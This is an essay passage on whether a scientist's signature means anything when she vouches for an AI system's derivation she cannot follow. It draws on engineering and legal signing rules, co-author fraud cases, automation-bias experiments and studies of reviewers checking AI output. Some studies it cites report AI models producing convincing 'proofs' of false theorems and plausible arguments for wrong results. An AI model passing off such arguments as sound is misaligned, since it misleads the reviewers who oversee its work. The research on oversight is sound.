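| Signer | What the signature attests | Checking required | Reliance permitted | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Competence in the subject, and responsible charge of the work | Supervision throughout, and enough knowledge to answer questions | On people she directs, and on engineers who seal their own parts | Hyatt Regency: licences revoked over a connection that nobody had calculated |
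| Lawyer | A belief, after reasonable inquiry, that the arguments and facts have support | Whatever inquiry is reasonable, using her own judgement | Limited: she can't leave the judgement to a colleague | *Mata*: a $5,000 fine over six cases that did not exist |
| Director | That the registration statement is true | A reasonable investigation, except of parts by named experts | On experts who have agreed to be named, unless there is reason to doubt them | *BarChris*: a director excused for the audited figures and liable for the rest |
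| Chief executive | That the report is accurate as far as he knows, and that he is responsible for the controls | Reviewing the report and evaluating the controls | On staff who report through those controls | Scrushy: acquitted, although five finance chiefs pleaded guilty |

None of these signers has to verify everything personally. Each vouches for a process she at least partly controls and for the competence of particular people. If something goes wrong, those people can be made to explain themselves, and they often have licences, jobs or money to lose. The rules differ in how much the signer must know. Engineers and lawyers are expected to be able to defend the content, while a director can rely on an auditor's figures that he couldn't have produced.

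The chemist controls some of the process behind her claim. She chose the system, wrote the instructions and decided what to do with the output, but she did not supervise the derivation as an engineer supervises a design. The system's record of 70 in 100 may be better evidence of its competence than a director usually has about his auditors, but that success rate would be too low for an auditor to keep many clients.

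She has no one at all behind the derivation who can be called to answer for it. If a critic challenges the ninth step, nobody can summon someone like Duncan or sue a firm like Peat Marwick. The company that built the system could partly fill this role if it agreed in writing to be named as the source of the derivation and accepted liability for errors in it, as an auditor does. Her readers would then have somebody to claim against, but they still might not have anyone who could explain the ninth step, since the company's engineers may understand it no better than she does.

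A director would also struggle to use an AI system as his expert under Section 11, because the expert must be someone whose profession gives authority to what they say and who can consent to being named. He would have to investigate the system's output himself.

### Was the signature ever the safeguard?

At the Hyatt, nobody did the calculation that was needed as a safeguard. The judges noted that the faults in the original drawings might not have mattered if somebody had properly reviewed the fabricator's drawings. Gillum's seal put his licence and his firm at stake, but it didn't lead to that review. He seems to have thought that his staff and the fabricator had dealt with it, and a penalty is unlikely to worry someone much if they are confident that nothing is wrong. The approvals may even have done harm, if people took them to mean that somebody else had done the calculation.

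In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the cited cases. The judge later used the signature to decide whom to fine, but having to sign had not prompted LoDuca to look up the cases himself.

These cases give a one-sided picture because courts rarely hear about signatures that prevented a mistake. When an engineer redoes a calculation because her seal will be on the drawing, the law reports don't record it. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing similar projects with and without a personal signature, which the court cases don't allow.

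After the collapse, the seal also left no doubt about who was responsible for the design, which a calculation could not have done. The board could therefore stop Gillum and Duncan from practising in Missouri. Barring them protects the public only if the next engineer to seal such a drawing can check it. Barring the chemist from publishing would remove one person who signs findings she can't follow, but her successor couldn't follow them any better.

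## Scientists who vouched for data they had not seen

In 2002, a committee judging the co-authors of fraudulent physics research found no accepted standard for how much of a colleague's work they should have checked, so it drew up a working one. In that case and three others, well-known scientists put their names to data they had not seen, though most could have checked it, unlike the chemist with her derivation.

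### Schön and his senior co-author

Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies, in 1998. He reported turning organic materials into superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors, and by 2001 he was writing a paper every eight days on average. Bertram Batlogg, a distinguished physicist who led Schön's research group, co-authored many of the papers.

Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) established in their *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that Schön made the devices, took the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone. No co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results. Schön applied a crucial insulating layer at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, and other physicists later found it hard to understand why Batlogg never went there to watch. Batlogg did ask probing questions,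 but he relied on Schön for the answers, which he thought satisfactory.

EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research* suggests that physicists would probably have received the work less eagerly without the names of Bell Labs and Batlogg. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results. In November 2001 Paul Solomon of IBM wrote a highly critical letter to *Nature*, which declined to publish it. In the spring of 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes two curves that the committee found in the files behind the figures. They were supposedly measured at different charge densities, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96 at every point except one.

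The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Labs fired Schön. The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, but said that co-authors "implicitly endorse the validity of the work" and considered separately whether each had met their professional responsibilities. It took account of each person's expertise, seniority and participation, rather than holding every co-author responsible for the whole of a paper. It found that nearly all of them had met their responsibilities. For Batlogg, it asked whether he "took a sufficiently critical stance" before others raised explicit doubts, but said it could not settle the matter while scientists had no consensus on collaborators' responsibilities.

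Batlogg told the reporter Steve Farrar that he had trusted Schön too much and had not scrutinised him adequately. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) also quotes an Oxford physicist who said that if a postdoc of his had produced such results, he would have been in the laboratory that night doing the experiments. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, has a better excuse, because he sends crystals to groups around the world and can't watch every measurement they make. He could vouch for his crystals, and nobody needed more from him. Batlogg, however, led the group and must have known how much attention its results would get.

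Batlogg had moved to a post in Zurich before the scandal broke. It cost him public criticism and a long list of retracted papers.

### Baltimore and Imanishi-Kari

In 1986 the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and five colleagues published a paper in *Cell* about antibody genes in mice. The data later disputed came from Thereza Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, not his. Margot O'Toole, a postdoc there, found notebook pages that conflicted with the paper. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Baltimore Case*, Baltimore refused to retract it. Congress held hearings in 1988 and 1989. In 1991 Baltimore and three co-authors retracted the paper, and he apologised for having defended the data and for not taking O'Toole seriously. He resigned as president of Rockefeller University the same year.

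The federal Office of Research Integrity charged Imanishi-Kari with fabrication in 1994 and recommended barring her from federal grants for ten years. She appealed, and the HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruled in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) that the office "did not prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence". The journalist Billy Goodman reported that Tufts University then made her an associate professor.

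So a scientist can stand by a colleague's unchecked work and be right that she didn't cheat, as Baltimore was about Imanishi-Kari. But the ruling in her favor did not establish that the paper he had signed was right. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity said that other scientists had been unable to reproduce its most significant findings. Ehrlich pointed out in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that even the panel couldn't deny there was much wrong with the paper. Baltimore himself had withdrawn his endorsement five years before the ruling.

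It didn't vindicate his treatment of O'Toole either. Hardwig is right that scientists often have to trust colleagues whose work they can't assess, but O'Toole was pointing to specific notebook pages that Baltimore could have gone through with her. Lang's *Questions of Scientific Responsibility* (1992), a critical dossier on the case from before the appeal, lists "the responsibility of answering questions about one's work" as its first issue. Baltimore had that responsibility even if nobody had committed fraud.

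### Green and his graduate co-author

In December 2014 *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia. They claimed that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' minds about same-sex marriage for months. The reported effect was huge, at 0.4 points on a five-point scale immediately and 0.8 after nine months, according to Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes*. The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the radio programme *This American Life* covered the study.

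Green accepted the data on faith, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coauthor Retracts Study on Changing Same-Sex Marriage Opinions through Direct Contact*. His name presumably made editors and reporters more willing to believe a graduate student's startling result.

Two other researchers, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, tried to run a follow-up and got very different results. They went back to the original paper and found irregularities, and the survey company that LaCour had supposedly hired knew nothing about the study. According to Borwein's *The 'train wreck' continues*, Green then asked LaCour for the original data, and LaCour confessed to having falsely described at least some of the data collection. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May 2015, and the journal did so on 28 May. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) records that Green agreed to the retraction but LaCour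 did not.

Green behaved about as well as anyone could once he knew there was a problem. He confronted his co-author, asked for the retraction and apologised to the journal's editors, reviewers and readers. But he could have asked to see the data or telephoned the survey company before publication, and of the endorsers in these cases, he most plainly failed to ask.

The 2014 paper's conclusion may have been roughly right. Kalla and Broockman later ran a real experiment on ten-minute conversations about the struggles of transgender people, and Retraction Watch's *Michael LaCour archives* describes its results as support for the paper's claim. But the paper's own data gave no reason to believe the claim, so anyone who believed it on Green's word would have been right only by luck.

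### The Surgisphere paper

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19. It reported that two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, did not help these patients and were associated with more deaths. The data came from Surgisphere, a small Chicago company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra, directed the heart and vascular centre at a leading Boston hospital. The World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trials.

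*The Lancet* also ran an editorial that repeated the results and warned about the drugs' effects on the heart. Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020) reports that the journal had to retract and replace the editorial too. The editorial's writers had relied on Mehra and his colleagues, who had relied on Desai.

Readers found the problems almost at once. According to Pain News Network's *Study Critical of Hydroxychloroquine Withdrawn by Medical Journal*, five Australian hospitals in the data set had more Covid-19 deaths than the whole country had recorded. CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reports that more than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for an independent check.

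Mehra and the two other authors from outside the company commissioned an audit, and Desai agreed to it. But Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data set, saying this would break its agreements with clients. On 4 June, 13 days after publication, the three authors withdrew the paper. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, said they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper by Mehra that used Surgisphere's data.

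Like the chemist, these three needed a company's cooperation to have questions investigated. When it refused, they could only withdraw their names and could not tell readers whether the result was false. They could have avoided this by making access to the data a condition of signing.

### Whether well-known names filtered errors or spread them

In none of the four cases did the well-known endorser find the problem.

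| Case | What the endorser could have examined | What exposed the problem | Time from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | The measurements as he took them, and the figures side by side | Physicists saw the same curves in different papers | About one to three years for the papers in *Science* |
| Baltimore | Imanishi-Kari's notebooks | A postdoc read the notebooks | Five years |
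| LaCour and Green | The raw survey data | Two researchers tried to run a follow-up | Under six months |
| Surgisphere | The hospital data, if the company had allowed it | Readers compared the figures with public death counts | 13 days |

Batlogg and Baltimore had a lot of reputation to lose, but in the signing model, putting a reputation at risk helps readers only through what the signer finds out. The people who exposed the problems were mostly less eminent. They had looked at the notebooks, the figures or the published totals, or had tried to repeat the work.

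It is harder to say whether the names helped the errors spread. A single-molecule transistor would have interested readers whoever reported it, and hydroxychloroquine was already famous because President Trump had promoted it. The names of *Science* and *The Lancet* may also have helped more than the authors' names did. But respected names do seem to have made people slower to suspect anything. Bell Labs' managers heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 and put them down to sloppiness. The editor of one chemical physics journal told Physics Today that referees have to assume authors are acting in good faith. That is reasonable, but if the referees were trusting the authors and the co-authors were trusting Schön, nobody was checking the data.

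There is better evidence that an honest co-author can speed up a correction. LaCour objected to the retraction of his paper, and the day before the *Lancet* paper was retracted, Desai said his company stood behind its studies. If either man had been the only author, the editors would probably have taken much longer to act. Schön's co-authors retracted eight papers in *Science* about five weeks after the committee reported. Baltimore, however, used his reputation to defend the paper, which slowed its correction for years.

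Even a prompt retraction doesn't stop people from using a false result. One of Schön's papers from 2000, which its journal retracted in 2003, had received 17 more citations by 2006.

Co-authors' careers can also suffer from a fraud they knew nothing about. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) followed the co-authors of fraudulent biomedical papers and found that many published less in the years after the retraction. There was no similar trend among scientists who retracted papers because of honest errors. If colleagues treat an AI system's mistake as an honest error, the chemist may have less to lose than Batlogg did, and her readers should infer less from her willingness to sign.

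### Only failures become cases

We can't use these four scandals, or the court cases about professional signatures, to measure how often an endorsement works. Suppose senior scientists in one field check 1,000 papers by junior colleagues, 50 of which rest on bad data. They quietly stop 40 of the 50. The other ten are published, and readers expose three. In a second field with the same number of bad papers, the senior scientists sign everything, so all 50 are published, and readers again expose three. A historian would find three scandals in each field, although the senior scientists caught 80% of the bad papers in one and none in the other.

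The known cases may not be representative. Martin Blume, who was editor-in-chief for the American Physical Society at the time of the Schön affair, said that the society's journals hardly ever got hints of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught". Famous authors are probably over-represented among the known failures, because more people try to build on their work. Co-authors who rightly stand by a colleague usually don't face congressional hearings as Baltimore did, so his partial vindication may be much more typical than it appears.

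The cases show that even a signer with a great reputation may not check the data. The false data may also have been unusually hard to catch, since Schön and LaCour were deceiving their co-authors. An AI system that simply makes a mistake isn't trying to hide it. But Batlogg's experience is still a warning to anyone who checks a source by asking it questions.

### Contributors and guarantors

Some scientists had wanted to change the rules well before the Schön affair. In the 1980s the medical researchers John Darsee and Robert Slutsky published many fraudulent papers, with the help of colleagues who accepted "gift" authorship of work they had little or nothing to do with. Some of those colleagues disowned the papers as soon as anyone questioned them, according to *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?*

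Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997), in *When Authorship Fails*, proposed replacing a paper's authors with a list of contributors and what each had done, so that they could take credit and responsibility for their own parts. The paper would also name some contributors as guarantors, who answer for the integrity of the whole work. ICMJE kept authors but came to recommend that journals publish each person's contribution. *Panel recommends changes at Science* (Fodor, 2006) reported that, after *Science* retracted fraudulent work by the stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk, an outside panel called for the journal to get more information about contributions and give extra scrutiny to papers likely to attract attention.

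An honest list of who did what on one of Schön's papers would have told readers that a single person had made the devices, measured them and handled all the data. That might have worried them more than Batlogg's name reassured them. Such a list isn't always enough, though. Anyone could see that the *Lancet* paper's data came from a company run by one of its authors. A guarantor, who answers for the whole paper, is meant to deal with this. If Batlogg had had to declare himself one, he might have gone to Konstanz first. But he might equally have signed because he was confident that somebody competent had done the work, as Gillum was when he sealed the Hyatt drawings.

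*The Lancet* now asks, more specifically, that more than one author has personally accessed and verified the data. The chemist and a co-author could both open the file containing the derivation, but neither could say they had verified it, so the paper's central claim would have no guarantor.

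## Experiments on whether accountable reviewers catch errors

Scandals and court cases leave out the errors that careful signers caught. Experimenters can count those too, because they plant the errors. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate errors. The 221 who replied found two on average, and none found more than five. Reviewers who had to sign their reports did no better than anonymous ones.

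*Keep calm and carry on* describes a larger study in which the journal's reviewers did about as badly. Three papers contained nine major errors each, and the 418 to 522 reviewers who read each paper found about three on average. Godlee, a medical editor who argued for signed reviews, counted five trials of them. Four found no difference in quality, as judged by editors and authors, and one found an improvement. That trial was at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, where signed reports scored 5.5% higher, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. Having to sign also made more reviewers decline to review.

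These trials are weak evidence about authors, since referees' names aren't on the claim and hardly anyone blames them when a paper fails. But the trials count against the idea that people find more errors simply because others will know who they are.

### When having to justify oneself helps

Psychologists have studied accountability in many other settings, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, makes no difference, or makes them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve it, he said, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience, respect that audience without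 knowing its views, and not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The audience's views matter because it is easy to agree with them. If I know that my head of department likes a hypothesis, I can endorse it without much thought, but if I don't know her view, I have to work out what she might object to. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, even if it wasn't the most accurate. Accountability can also change only what people say. The National Academies note that intelligence analysts may shift their stated opinion to suit a superior without thinking any harder about the evidence.

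Many researchers prefer process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, to outcome accountability, in which they answer only for how it turned out. They worry that people who expect to be judged on results become anxious and cling to failing projects, though some experiments have found benefits from outcome accountability.

An ordinary signature on a paper provides little of what Tetlock recommends. The chemist signs after months of work on the study, and her readers will mostly judge her by whether the claim holds up. If a critic writes to her afterwards, she is under pressure to defend a claim she has already made, as Baltimore was. A journal could do better by telling her, before she chooses a system, that an editor she doesn't know will ask how she assessed its record. That would be process accountability for her decision to rely on the system, and she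 can answer for that decision.

### Following an automated aid

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine's instructions when other evidence contradicts them.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a flight simulator. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed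 none. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people who were accountable for accuracy showed less automation bias, but some other forms of accountability did not help. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a similar result for 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Those whose decision aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but there was no such difference among accountable students.

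The best support so far for the idea that responsibility makes people more accurate comes from tasks in which the accountable person had another source of information to check. For example, students who distrusted the aid in Skitka's experiment could look at a gauge.

### People checking current AI systems

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The experimenters chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the fourth experiment, with 843 participants, some people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

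| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

(The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. At these rates they lost about six cents per question, so they would have been better off declining every question. In an earlier experiment in the series, with no money at stake, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

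A few cents is a small incentive compared with a career, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether a reputation at stake would have a larger effect. It is also unclear whether the money made anybody better at recognising bad advice, because the AI was almost always wrong and people would have got more right just by using it less.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates these two possibilities in an experiment with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. When the system presented its advice differently, people accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The change mostly made people more likely to agree with the system. Their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, but they would have scored 75% by agreeing every time.

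Reviewers who become more suspicious can be just as indiscriminate, rejecting true findings as readily as false ones. Suppose the chemist has 100 findings from her system, 70 of them true. If the threat of blame makes her throw out 20 at random, about 14 of those will be true and 6 false, and the claims she signs will still be only 70% likely to be true.

### What experts catch in long arguments

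Experts know more than people answering questions about films, but they have rarely been tested in this way on long arguments. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that in controlled trials human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. Gusev and Bernal Neira found few comparable measurements for published proofs.

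Experts seem to be quite good at judging an error that somebody has already pointed out. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors examined 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and agreed that 26 were genuine. In the other three, the judge had wrongly faulted a proof for leaving out a case that a longer human proof included. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that its researchers confirmed 263 of 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI.

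Errors are harder to find when nobody has flagged them. The same AI checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains why proofs are especially difficult. If one intermediate statement is false, every later step may still follow from the one before, so a reader who checks only whether each step follows will find nothing wrong. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested current models on flawed results in economics. The models did not identify the flawed results on their own, and one of them produced plausible arguments for incorrect proofs. Once a human had a particular step in mind, though, the models made it much easier to check.

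So a person who suspects the right step can accomplish a lot by having an AI system do the algebra. The chemist's critic suspects the ninth step of her derivation and could test it this way, but she has no suspicions of her own to start from.

Reviewers of AI-written code are in a better position because they can run it. Even so, in a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 51% said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code AI agents write. The survey collected developers' opinions and didn't measure how many bugs they missed.

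### Radiologists and the earlier experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest evidence that experts can be misled. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
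|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and the training to read it. After the first ten, the suggestions failed 30% of the time, the same rate as the chemist's system, but the radiologists had not seen any record of how often they failed and might have been more careful if they had.

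Experience protected people more fully in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans on which an AI system had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 23% with them. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

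*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination did better in tasks where people outperformed the AI, plausibly because people who are better at a task are also more likely to know when to overrule the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so we can infer little from them about how often people would outperform current systems. If AI systems now outperform people at more tasks, adding a human reviewer may make results worse more often.

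### What lets a reviewer add accuracy

A reviewer adds accuracy by catching errors that the system and its other checkers miss, without rejecting too much that is right. It helps if her mistakes differ from theirs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so the others caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when people pool reviews. In all seven errors that no system found, he had deleted information from a paper. A human who asks what a paper ought to contain might catch more of those.

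Reviewers who make the same mistakes add much less than reviewers who err independently. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth only about two independent votes. A human reviewer can also add little if she reads the AI's verdict first and is persuaded by it, because she may then repeat its errors.

A reviewer is less likely to be persuaded by the machine if she has information of her own, such as the chemist's unpublished measurements. But she also has to use that information, and most of Skitka's students followed wrong instructions while accurate gauges were on the screen. An experimenter or editor could make her more likely to use it by asking her to record her own answer before she sees the machine's.

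Reviewers' time is scarcer now that AI systems write so much. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on several fields of science and engineering, and within a day one run had produced more notes than they could read in a week. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Being accountable for all of the output doesn't let a reviewer read faster, so she can only read less of it carefully or refuse to approve what she hasn't read.

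A quick test saves time and is harder to get around with a persuasive argument. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a benchmark in which researchers gave AI models false theorems to prove, and the strongest model produced a "proof" about 29% of the time. The paper concludes that a check must come from a source that the prover can't satisfy just by getting it to agree, such as a proof checker. A reviewer's judgement that an argument looks convincing doesn't meet this standard. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, explanations from the AI help mainly when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise them. Holding reviewers responsible can give them that reason, though it can't make an explanation easier to follow.

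### Claims that no reviewer can assess

Suppose a reviewer catches a third of false claims and never rejects a true one. If she reviews 100 findings from the chemist's system, she stops 10 of the 30 false ones, and about 78% of the 90 she passes are true. If she caught 70% of false claims, about 89% of the findings she passed would be true. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of subtle errors planted in real papers, so the higher catch rate is possible for some kinds of error.

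But these calculations need a detection rate, and experimenters can measure one only if they know which answers are wrong. In nearly all these experiments, the reviewer could in principle have found the answer by looking at the gauge, the scan or the paper. If nobody can follow a derivation, an experimenter can't count the errors in it, and a detection rate measured on psychology papers may be far too high for it. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to understand the argument to plant them. The evidence therefore applies more directly to the editor who is short of time, or the co-author who could have asked a statistician, than to the chemist.

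The experiments on film questions come closer to her position, because many participants had no good way to tell whether the AI was right. Declining was the sensible choice, but people with money at stake did so only a little more often when the AI was available. However, their AI was nearly always wrong, and hers is usually right.

An experimenter could get closer still by giving scientists derivations that they can't follow but that specialists have already checked. Some of the scientists would have to sign for the derivations they accepted and explain their choice, and others would not. If the accountable group accepted a higher proportion of true claims, it would probably be because they had studied the system's record more carefully, noticed which problems it tends to get wrong, or asked a specialist, since reading the derivations more closely would not have helped them.

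## Who is blamed and who pays when the signer could not know

People who call a signature like the chemist's "only legal cover" rarely mention that it protects the journal and the company that built the AI system. If her claim fails, the journal can say that she agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and the company can say that it told users to check the output. Signing may leave her worse off, since anyone who wants to complain now has her name.

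### The person nearest the machine

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor shut itself down after maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed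 the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The operators did turn off the pumps, and Elish doesn't deny that this made things worse. But they were acting on the information the control room's designers had given them. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

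Rules can make someone responsible before anything goes wrong. Under a US regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. ICMJE's rule similarly makes humans responsible for ensuring the accuracy of AI-generated content, whether or not the author could have checked it.

Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault unless patients said they were in pain. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents, and that the machine had plainly failed to work as designed.

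Like those technicians, the chemist had nothing in front of her that showed the error. But a system that is right 70 times in 100 is working as usual when it produces a false claim, so its makers can deny that it malfunctioned. The chemist had also signed and published the claim, whereas no technician had published a signed statement that the dose was correct.

Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and news coverage of them, so she can't say how often people blame the wrong person.

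### Overseers who cannot oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. The experiments on automation bias support him. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human has the final say. This shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm, and the company that sold it, to the employee who uses it. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit based on facial recognition. If the rules require an officer to confirm every match, the officer's superiors can treat such an arrest as the officer's mistake.

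Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the overseers can do their job. The public would also have to be able to review the plan and reject it.

A journal could apply the same test to its own rules. If it requires authors to ensure the accuracy of AI-generated content, it should have some evidence that they can. There is no such evidence in the chemist's case, so her assurance would protect the journal without making the claim any more likely to be true.

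Unlike a police officer whose superiors hand him a piece of software, an author chooses the system and gets credit if the claim holds up. That weakens her complaint that the blame is unfair, though not the complaint of a postdoc whose professor told him to sign. But it doesn't help her readers, who may think somebody has checked the claim because the rules require it.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains how a reviewer can lose the ability to review without any change in the rules. An AI system can produce one more result at almost no cost, but examining it properly still takes someone's time. As output grows, the reviewer stays in place but has less time for each case. The American health insurer Cigna reportedly had a system that let its doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients had to appeal to get their cases examined.

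The same thing could happen to authors. Two mathematicians who sign five papers a year between them can spend months on each. If a company asks them to sign 500, they have less than a working day per paper, but the statement above their names can stay the same. The essay proposes asking which safeguards would grow if use of a system grew a hundredfold, who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system. To have good answers, a company would need to hire more mathematicians or release fewer papers. Neither would help the chemist, because the chemist's problem isn't a shortage of time.

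### What mock jurors hold against doctors

Researchers have studied how people judge someone who relied on AI, mostly by asking the public about doctors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports on an experiment that recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed its checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI system that the hospital used routinely. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

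*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, not juries, in such cases.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
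|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published figure for German doctors in the second row is 60.07, an obvious misprint. The value here comes from the reported differences between the groups.)

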